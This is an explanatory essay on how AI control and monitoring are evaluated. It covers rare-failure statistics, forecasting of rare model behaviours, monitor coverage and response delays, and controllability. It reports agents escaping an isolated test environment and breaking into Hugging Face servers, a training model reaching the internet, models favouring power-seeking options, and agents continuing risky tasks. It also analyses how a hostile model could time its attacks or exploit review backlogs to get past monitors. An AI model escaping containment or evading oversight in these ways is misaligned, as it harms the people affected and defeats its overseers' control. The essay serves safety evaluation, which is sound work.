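| Failure rate per use | 100 uses | 1,000 uses | 52,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

In a control evaluation, the failure rate is the chance that one attempt at harm succeeds, so *n* is the number of attempts. *n* can be as high as the number of uses, because a hostile model could attempt harm in every use.

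The formula also shows how much testing a strong claim requires. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure over *n* uses is at most 1%, the company needs

ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

failure-free trials for every use. For one year of code changes, that is about 15.5 million trials.

Larger deployments need even lower failure rates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran AI agents continuously, a failure probability of one in a billion could still produce many failures. Training may leave such small probabilities behind. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), newly trained models often produce undesirable outputs at high rates, and later training and safeguards only make those outputs improbable.

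### What aviation software taught about testing

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

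Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to test for such rare failures. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a single failure is too little data for a good estimate.

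Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first few fixes. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

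The returns diminish because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long run of failure-free testing to trust the fix. A blue team that changes its protocol after a successful attack has the same problem, because its earlier clean trials tested the old protocol.

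The second way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli show that testing can't establish independence at this level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of finding no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

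A company that multiplies the miss rates of two AI monitors assumes that their misses are independent. If each monitor misses one attack in 1,000, multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss the same attack. Confirming that rate directly would take about 3 million attacks with none missed by both monitors.

Littlewood and Strigini ask how much a long period without failure should reassure someone who has no other information about the system. Using Bayes' theorem and one way of representing complete ignorance, they find that after *t* hours without a failure,

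chance of lasting another *s* hours = *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

A year without failure therefore gives only an even chance of another year without failure. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure can claim even odds of a million more failure-free hours only if they already had strong reasons to expect them before the test.

Neither paper says that testing is useless. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can practically collect, and they reject the common reading that they had set one numerical limit for all software. Cheaper computing had also made much more testing feasible. Butler and Finelli had already calculated that the million-year test would take only about 16 days for a system that received one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second.

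AI developers can run many trials in parallel, so 15.5 million short trials might be possible, although each one would need to include the protocol's human reviews or a good imitation of them. As testing gets easier, Littlewood and Strigini expect other doubts to matter more, such as whether the test environment and the method of judging results are sound. If the company's grading program never recognises a certain kind of flaw, more trials will only make the company more confident in a wrong answer.

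Another solution is to need less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention British guidance for nuclear power stations that didn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so engineers had to add separate safety mechanisms. The company could similarly limit how much damage one bad code change can do.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a test

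*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test request will produce a bad response, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast bad responses in a larger deployment. This gives more information than an ordinary test, which records only whether a response was bad. Two requests can both produce acceptable responses in an ordinary test even though one would produce a bad response once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

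Suppose the company wants to know how often its model will claim to have run tests that it never ran. It takes 1,000 typical requests and proceeds in four steps:

1. For each request, it measures the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a response to that request shows the behaviour. It can sample many responses and count. If it is interested in one exact response, it can often calculate the probability directly from the model.
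2. It ranks the requests and finds the *extreme quantiles*. For a number *n*, the quantile is the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. A deployment with *n* requests should contain about one that high, so this is also the forecast for its worst request.
3. It converts the ten highest probabilities into scores and fits a straight line to them.
4. It extends the line to the size of the deployment and converts the result back into a probability.

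The score for an elicitation probability *p* is

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

and the line is

ln(share of requests with a higher score) = *a* × score + *b*

For a deployment of *n* requests, the share is 1 ÷ *n*, so the forecast is

score of the worst request = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

The published version of this last formula has a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from the line above it.

In this invented example, *a* is −3.32 and *b* is −11.98:

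| One request in | Reaches an elicitation probability of | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | −1.53 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10% | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | −0.14 | Forecast |

The score rises by the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst request in the test produced the behaviour 1% of the time, so a test with one response per request would probably have missed it. In a deployment with 100,000 requests, the worst request would be expected to produce it about a third of the time.

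The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, for which the line becomes nearly straight at high scores. They give reasons to expect this for language models, but their main evidence is that the assumption fitted most of their data reasonably well.

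Risk can also add up across many requests that are each less risky than the worst one. If each of 100,000 requests had an elicitation probability of just 0.001%, the chance of at least one bad response would be 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this *aggregate risk* and the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level.

### How accurate the forecasts were

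In tests of whether people could misuse a model, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases. An unbiased method would do so about half the time, so this one overestimates the risk more often than not. A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases.

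If a forecast of 1% is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Where it falls in that range might determine whether the company can use the model at all.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose actions that increased its own power or kept it running. The researchers gave the model many different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions. In one question, it could either create new policies, which would give it more influence, or analyse existing ones. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But when no job description in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the situation where a developer most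 needs a forecast.

Forecasts can also help a red team plan its work. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between generating many queries with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. Their choices were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% if they had always chosen the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, their choices were right 79% of the time.

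The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would be too expensive. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which requests were in the test, and the method doesn't yet give a margin of error.

### More direct measurements

Other researchers try to measure a rare probability for a particular request without waiting for the behaviour to occur naturally. If a response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 500 ordinary samples will contain no example 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, using a technique called *importance sampling*. It samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered model produces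 the behaviour in 100 of 500 responses, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimate for the original is then

(100 ÷ 500) × (1 ÷ 2,000) = 1 in 10,000

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They use its internal activations to identify unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour, and periodically shift their effort towards those responses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that precise estimates for individual cases could be used as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

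These techniques don't show whether the requests in a test resemble those in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, address this by using real conversations. They remove personal details, keep the beginning of each conversation, and have a new model write the next response. They can count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs before release, and OpenAI, where they work, can repeat the measurement on real traffic after release.

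The researchers tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations according to The Decoder. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before seeing the real data. Their post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports that when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline that used deliberately difficult prompts.

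Real conversations make a test more representative, but they don't make rare events easier to count. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution for very rare events. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had tested one model and revealed no failures, the true rate could still be about 1 in 430,000. The company's coding model uses tools, and according to the researchers' post, tool use is the hardest case to simulate because the simulation must also reproduce files, network services and other things the model can affect.

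### A model that chooses its moment

Jones and colleagues assume that requests in the test and in deployment come from the same *distribution*, meaning that each kind of request is as common in one as in the other. They acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their requests to it, but leave such changes for later work. A hostile model can make test results a poor guide to deployment even when the requests don't change, because it can choose which ones to exploit.

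Suppose an attack on the company's protocol works half the time on 2 out of every 1,000 coding tasks and never on the rest. If the red team attacks randomly chosen tasks, it succeeds in 0.1% of trials and has a 74% chance of no successes in 300 trials. In that case, the company would report a failure rate below 1%. But a model that could recognise the vulnerable tasks would attack only those and succeed half the time.

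Letting the red team also choose when to attack makes the test fairer, but the test has to include a good opportunity. A random sample of 300 tasks has a 55% chance of containing none of the vulnerable kind. The company could add unusual cases, such as urgent repairs or work during holidays, and report their results separately.

Forecasting the worst query seems better suited to this problem than taking an average, because it estimates the best opportunity to misbehave that a model would get in a large deployment. But the forecast assumes that each request has the same elicitation probability in the test as in real use. A model that misbehaves only when it is certain that the situation is real could have an elicitation probability of zero on every test request. There would then be no rising tail to extrapolate from, however many requests the test included.

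Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts with data from the deployment. This would reduce the problem of changing requests, because the newest data would come from current use. But it would give no warning about a model that behaved perfectly until its first serious attempt to cause harm.

### What happens after the monitor catches an attempt

The outcome over many attempts depends on the safety score for single attempts and also on whether the model can continue after the monitor catches it.

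Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of being caught, and the remaining 5% fail without anyone noticing. If a catch ends the deployment, the model can try again only after an unnoticed failure, when its chances are the same as before. Let *q* be the probability that it eventually succeeds:

*q* = 0.05 + 0.05 × *q*, so *q* = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

If the company blocks each attempt it catches but keeps using the model, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

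1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The monitor is equally good in both cases. In general, if an attempt succeeds with probability *s* and the monitor catches it with probability *c*, the chance of eventual success when a catch ends the deployment is

*s* ÷ (*s* + *c*)

This can reverse the order of two protocols. Compare the one above with an invented alternative under which most attempts fail without being noticed:

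| | First protocol | Second protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | 5% | 1% |
| Monitor catches attempt | 90% | 5% |
| Attempt fails unnoticed | 5% | 94% |
| Safety score | 95% | 99% |
| Eventual success if a catch ends the deployment | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| Success within 100 attempts if it doesn't | 99.4% | 63% |

The second protocol has the better safety score and is also safer if the company never stops using the model. But if the company ends the deployment after catching an attempt, the first is safer, because the second gives a hostile model many more chances to try again. Testers should therefore report how many attempts the monitor catches as well as how many fail.

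The 5.3% figure assumes that the company ends the deployment after the first catch. If it ended the deployment only after the third catch, the chance of a success before then would be 15%. If it treated half of the catches as honest mistakes and carried on, the chance would be 10%. If it replaced the model after each catch with an equally hostile one, the chance of at least one success over ten such deployments would be 42%.

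The company has to confirm an attempt before ending the deployment, though, because most flags may be false alarms. The calculation should therefore use the probability that the company catches an attempt and recognises it as deliberate before the model can try again.

The formula also assumes that the chances are the same for every attempt. A model that expects to get no more attempts once it is caught has a reason to wait for a better opportunity than average. Testers should therefore let the red team plan when to attack, and measure success over a whole deployment instead of multiplying results from separate attempts.

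### The half-life of control

Some failures can't be undone. If a deployment has a fixed chance *h* of permanently losing control of the model in each period, the chance that control survives *t* periods is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. The *control half-life* is the time after which this chance has fallen to 50%:

half-life = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *h*) ≈ 0.69 ÷ *h*

When *h* is 1%, the half-life is about 69 periods. That is 69 years if the chance is 1% a year, but 16 months if it is 1% a week. The calculation should include only permanent losses. A security flaw that the company can find and repair next week may do harm, but it doesn't end control over the model.

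The formula assumes that periods are independent and equally risky, so the chance of losing control in the next period is 1% however long control has lasted. A different assumption can change the result a lot.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is hostile. A hostile model has a 10% chance of escaping control in each period, and a harmless one has no chance. The risk in the first period is again 1%, but the chance that control lasts never falls below 90%, so control has no half-life. Each period without an escape is also evidence that the model is harmless, though much weaker evidence if a hostile model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

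The risk could also grow, for example if the company kept installing stronger models behind the same safeguards. If it started at 1% and became 5% larger each period, the chance that control survived would fall below half after 31 periods instead of 69.

Even under the simple assumption, a long half-life is difficult to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that it is at least *T* periods, the company needs

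ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 4.3

times as many test periods without a loss. For a half-life of 69 weeks, that is about 300 weeks, or nearly six years. The company could shorten the wait by running many simulated deployments in parallel, but each would have to last a full week, give the red team the opportunities that real use would offer, and include the company's response to anything the monitor caught.

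## From detection in a test to harm prevented in use

A monitor prevents harm only if it covers the work in which the model makes its attempt and a person or program acts on the flag in time. The imaginary company's testers treated both conditions as met. They ran the monitor on every trial and counted an attempt as stopped as soon as the monitor flagged it.

### Three rates multiplied together

In real use, the chance of preventing harm is a product of conditional probabilities:

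chance of prevention = *P*(monitor covers the attempt) × *P*(monitor flags it, if covered) × *P*(someone stops it in time, if flagged)

Suppose the company's monitor covers 95% of attempts and flags 90% of those, and the engineers stop 80% of the flagged attempts in time. The company then prevents 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68.4% of attempts, although the laboratory score was 90%. The table shows what it would gain by perfecting one rate and leaving the others alone:

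| Improvement | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 68.4% |
| Perfect coverage | 72% |
| Perfect detection | 76% |
| Perfect response | 85.5% |

A blue team that works only on the monitor can therefore never get past 76%.

The rates have to describe attempts at harm, not ordinary work. If the monitor covers 95% of the company's traffic but half of all attempts happen in the other 5%, the company stops only 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 36% of attempts. Similarly, engineers who deal with 80% of routine alarms in time may do worse with a real attack, which could be harder to recognise.

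### Checking before an action or reviewing it afterwards

If a check comes before an action, the action can't go ahead until the check is done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a mode like this in the company's programming tool, Codex. A second model reviews any step that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. A check that blocks every flagged action makes the response automatic, so the imaginary company would stop 85.5% of attempts. But checks also delay honest work, and a two-minute check on each of 50 steps would add 100 minutes to a code change.

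Review afterwards lets the model keep working, but it prevents harm only if

time until the check + time to raise the alert + time to act < time until nobody can undo the harm

Suppose the left-hand side adds up to 45 minutes. The monitor may be equally good at detecting when the model plants a flaw in code and when it sends a list of customers to an outsider. But if the code goes out with the nightly release, the engineers have hours to remove the flaw, whereas the list is gone within seconds.

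Engineers can often reverse a code change, restore a deleted file from a backup or replace a stolen password, but they can't make an outsider forget what was on the leaked list. Other harms are only partly reversible. Removing a flaw after two days protects customers from then on, but doesn't help those attackers had already reached.

The company could therefore have people review changes beforehand only when it couldn't undo the damage they might cause. If 50 of its 1,000 weekly changes were in that group, reviewing them for half an hour each would take 25 hours, instead of 500 hours for all 1,000. It could also make more harms reversible, for example by keeping better backups or holding every release for a day.

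Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) build this time limit into their definition of losing control in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. In their definition, a developer has lost control when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They note that both OpenAI and Anthropic have described reviewing their internal coding agents after a session ends. Engineers may then have accepted the code before the monitor's rating arrives. A late rating can still help them reverse the change if the code hasn't yet done any damage.

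### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

The imaginary company's engineers can review 20 changes a week. If 25 flags arrive each week, the backlog grows by five a week. After ten weeks, a new flag waits behind 50 others, which take two and a half weeks to review. Most flags are false because harmful work is rare, but the real ones wait just as long.

Delays become serious even before the engineers reach their limit, because flags arrive irregularly. The simplest queueing model assumes that flags arrive at random, that reading times vary widely, and that people read flags in order of arrival. If the engineers can review *c* flags a week and *f* arrive, then

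average time from flag to verdict = 1 ÷ (*c* − *f*) weeks

chance of a verdict within *t* weeks = 1 − e⁻⁽ᶜ⁻ᶠ⁾ᵗ

Suppose the company has one working day to stop an attempt, or 0.2 of a five-day week, and that the engineers recognise every real attempt they read. With 95% coverage and 90% detection, the results are:

| Flags per week | Average time to a verdict | Verdict within one day | Attempts stopped |
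|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 days | 86% | 74% |
| 16 | 1.25 days | 55% | 47% |
| 18 | 2.5 days | 33% | 28% |
| 19 | 5 days | 18% | 15% |

A more sensitive monitor can make the company less safe. If a lower threshold raised detection from 90% to 99% and flags from 10 to 18 a week, the share of attempts stopped would fall from 74% to 31%. In a laboratory test where every flag counted as a success, only the rise in detection would be visible.

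Reading faster might help. If the engineers skimmed and doubled their capacity to 40 a week, they would reach almost all 18 flags within a day. Even if they overlooked 40% of the real attempts, the company would stop about 51%, compared with 28% when they read carefully but too late. It may be better to read the most dangerous flags first, as long as the monitor can identify them. The company could also hold all flagged work until somebody has read it. That would prevent the harm, but the backlog would delay honest work.

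The formula is probably too optimistic about emergencies. It assumes that flags arrive independently, but one real incident can set off dozens of flags within an hour.

Carlucci and colleagues warn that the number of reviewers often stays fixed while the use of AI agents grows. If the company's flags started at 10 a week and increased by 5% each week, they would exceed the engineers' capacity after 15 weeks, even if the monitor and the model stayed the same.

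### How safeguards fall out of date

Developers usually set a monitor's thresholds using their current model. When a new model replaces it, behaviour can change suddenly while the thresholds stay the same. Carlucci and colleagues add that staff may get a new model before anyone has finished testing it or built monitors to suit it. If the imaginary company's detection rate fell from 90% to 60% after such a change, it would stop 45.6% of attempts instead of 68.4%, even though its last laboratory score would still be 90%. The researchers propose that developers detect any such mismatch, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to work the existing ones can cover.

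Other changes happen slowly. Staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and don't strengthen review requirements as the amount of work increases. Each decision may be reasonable, but productivity pressure and fatigue from false alarms push them all toward weaker safeguards. If coverage, detection and timely response each fell by five percentage points, the company would stop 57.4% of attempts, a loss of 11 points.

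A good alert can also fail to prevent harm because decisions take too long. In one of the paper's scenarios, the people in charge correctly conclude that they need to shut down an agent, but the organisation's procedure delays the order until it is too late. Carlucci and colleagues examined public documents and found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw it. They acknowledge that someone inside a company may hold that power without the public knowing.

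They took their methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to a generic developer that they pieced together from public documents. They haven't confirmed that any of these problems occurs at a real company or estimated how likely each one is. Their account of gradual decline also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it may understate the danger from a model that deliberately exploits weak safeguards.

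One proposal is for developers to regularly report how much activity they monitor, how long they take to intervene after an alert, and how much AI-written code there is per reviewer. To protect security, the public would see only summaries, and a designated auditor would get the full data.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI disclosed in March that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was not monitored, according to IT Brief UK. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* gives OpenAI's own figure for the delay before review, about 30 minutes.

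METR's outside estimate of coverage was lower, at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that METR and Redwood Research employees carried out inside OpenAI from 21 July, with access to its code and staff. The estimate applies to the monitoring system as it was up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system.

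The two coverage figures don't necessarily conflict, because coding is only part of what agents do inside an AI company. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on coding rather than research workloads. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the developer states what it is a percentage of. At the imaginary company's detection and response rates, 99.9% coverage would stop about 72% of attempts, and 75% to 94% coverage would stop between 54% and 68%.

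On 26 August, OpenAI published targets for responding to alerts from its monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag something concerning, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is also moving towards checking its most important training runs and its internal coding traffic at least every 30 minutes. These goals don't show how fast people have responded in practice.

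By 29 October, OpenAI said it monitored all internal Codex traffic. It also said it monitored all evaluations and reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, and any model at least as capable. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that the monitoring covered most workloads for somewhat weaker models. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI extended the claim to all internal deployments in which frontier models use tools. METR's exercise didn't assess the expanded system, so the only support for these later claims is OpenAI's own statements.

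Help Net Security also reports that people at Anthropic review roughly 30 summaries of internal agent activity a week. That figure gives the reviewers' capacity, but whether a backlog is forming also depends on how many summaries need review.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it describes the break-in as an unintended result of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

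Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved on 20 July, after an alert the day before.

One problem in the Hugging Face incident was that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active in the evaluations where it began, as Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports. A monitor can't prevent harm where it isn't running, however high its detection rate.

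OpenAI's response to the warnings was also a problem. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that staff had noticed agents reaching the internet by late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the people on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs, then resumed its hacking evaluations two days later. The technical report acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood the significance of the agents' actions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

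OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some of the early warnings could have triggered an earlier response. The warnings are easier to interpret now than they were at the time, and some concerned separate events. A higher detection rate in the laboratory would not have fixed the missing coverage or changed the decision to let the run continue.

The speed of detection also mattered. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work on Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours. A weekly review would have come too late, but an alert within half an hour could have left time to intervene.

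### A known case and a new one

When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its strengthened monitors running, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

OpenAI's staff already knew about the incident when they strengthened the monitors, so catching it in a replay is only weak evidence that the monitors would catch other attacks. Suppose the imaginary company thinks its improved monitor is equally likely to catch 90% of new kinds of attack or only 30%. If the engineers designed the improvements around a past attack, the monitor will catch that attack in either case, so a successful replay leaves the odds at 50–50. If the monitor catches an attack its designers had never seen,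 the probability that it is the 90% version rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

A replay also doesn't test how people respond to a warning. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents, but nobody had to decide during the replay whether to stop a valuable test. In June, people received an alert and let the test continue. Replaying one incident doesn't measure how many false alarms the same settings would cause in ordinary work. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that there is no published independent validation.

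A real case in September is better evidence because the monitors were watching live activity. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Still, this is one case, and like the July incident, it involved a model getting out of an isolated environment. It also came to light because the monitors caught it, so we can't tell from it how many other cases they missed.

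OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *How we measure alignment*. It uses fixed tests to track known failures from one model to the next, and says a central research question is how well such measurements apply to unfamiliar situations. Its monitoring programme also includes simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

The imaginary company could test coverage, detection and response together with unannounced drills. Its red team would submit harmless imitations of new attacks across all the work the model does, at ordinary times of the week, and count how many the company stopped before a real attack would have done damage. If the company stopped 68 of 100, its true rate of stopping attacks like those would probably be between about 58% and 77%. To find out whether the failures came from coverage, detection or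 response, the testers would also need to record whether the monitor checked each attempt, when it raised a flag, and when somebody acted.

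## Whether the trade-off measures controllability

If the imaginary company stops 68 of 100 attacks in a drill, that result depends on its model, its monitor, its engineers and their working hours. Whether it also shows how controllable the model is depends on what "controllable" means, and engineers, AI safety researchers and the people who run control evaluations define it differently.

### Reaching any state

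In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. The state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. Many systems that change in steps follow the equation

next state = *A* × state + *B* × input

where the matrix *A* describes how the system changes by itself and the matrix *B* describes what the inputs do to it. Under Rudolf Kalman's rank condition, a system with *n* state variables is controllable exactly when

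rank of [*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] = *n*

The rank is the number of independent directions in which the columns of the matrix point.

A cart on a frictionless track has two state variables, position and velocity. Each second, its position changes by its velocity, and a motor can add a push to its velocity. The push changes only the velocity, so *B* is the column (0, 1). A second later the extra velocity has also moved the cart, so *AB* is (1, 1). These columns point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. The motor can move it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 3 with a push of 3 and then a push of −3.

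If a winch replaces the motor and shifts the cart along the track without changing its velocity, *B* and *AB* are both (1, 0), the rank is 1, and no input can stop a moving cart. The same cart is controllable with the motor but not with the winch, so even in control theory, controllability is a property of a system together with its inputs.

Kalman's condition doesn't account for limits on the inputs. If the motor could push by at most 1, the same trip would take four seconds instead of two, but the rank would still be 2. The condition also assumes the cart doesn't try to defeat the motor. Nobody has an equation like this for a language model writing software, and a hostile model would choose its behaviour with the overseer's inputs in mind.

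### Monitoring, correcting and stopping

AI safety researchers usually use "controllability" to mean that people keep some power over a system while it runs. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes human controllability as the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override what an AI system does. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, require that people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain a system, and that it stays as useful as usual when they don't intervene.

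Other definitions focus on the people instead of the AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They stress that control is relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a company's managers might control what the company releases while an individual engineer can't get the model to follow a particular plan.

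A control evaluation measures how much safe work a given overseer can get from a model. This is narrower than the usual meaning of control in AI safety, and the two can differ sharply. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. But a model that nobody could predict or steer would still get a perfect safety score in a control evaluation if the company caught every harmful output.

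### A property of the whole arrangement

The safety score is defined as the share of trials in which a red team fails to cause a particular harm. Changing the red team, the harm, the tasks, the protocol or the protocol's resources can change the score even if the model stays the same, so the score is not a property of the model alone. When people write the attacks themselves, the safety trials may not run the model at all.

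Li, Feng and Sun gave 900 risky tasks to an AI agent based on GPT-5.2, testing it under different sets of safeguards. Each task included a condition that should have made the agent stop or hold back. The agent carried on in 63% of tasks with no added safeguards, 58% with one set of safety add-ons and 59% with another. The difference between the two sets of add-ons could be chance. These figures measure how often the agent stops or holds back when it should, not how well a protocol works against a determined adversary, and the main results don't include a usefulness score. They still show that a score for GPT-5.2 would be incomplete without stating the safeguards used.

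Testers could try to remove the dependence on particular teams by defining a model's controllability as

the highest usefulness of any protocol the overseer can afford, if safety must be at least *s* against every attack

This definition no longer depends on one protocol or one red team, but it still depends on the tasks, the definition of harm, the trusted models and the budget. Nobody can try every protocol and every attack, so any measured value would still depend on how good the blue and red teams were.

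The measure can still be useful. The boiling point of water depends on air pressure, but people can measure it and compare it with alcohol's at a stated pressure.

### The same model with a different audit budget

Suppose that the company is choosing between two models, A and B, and that its monitor decides which of 1,000 weekly changes the engineers read. As before, engineers who make no mistakes keep usefulness at 80%. Model A's flaws vary in how suspicious they look. With model B, 65% of the flaws are blatant, and the monitor can't tell the rest from ordinary code. These invented results differ only in the audit budget:

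| Reviews per week | Safety with model A | Safety with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 65% |
| 50 | 75% | 67% |
| 200 | 92% | 72% |

Model A looks barely controllable to a company that can review 10 changes a week and fairly controllable to one that can review 200. Model B is safer than model A with 10 reviews a week, but model A is safer with 50 or more, so no ranking of the two models is correct for every company.

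The company could instead report the smallest budget that achieves a required safety score. For 90% safety, model A needs fewer than 200 reviews a week and model B needs more than 700. This is often easier to interpret because it expresses controllability as an amount of work, which the company can compare with how much its staff can do. But the models' ranking can still depend on the safety score the company requires.

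### Comparing one generation with the next

When a new model replaces an old one, the company can test it with the old monitor or with the best trusted monitor available by then. Suppose it does both, with the same tasks, protocol and audit budget, and gets these safety scores:

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 75% | 85% |
| New model | 55% | 70% |

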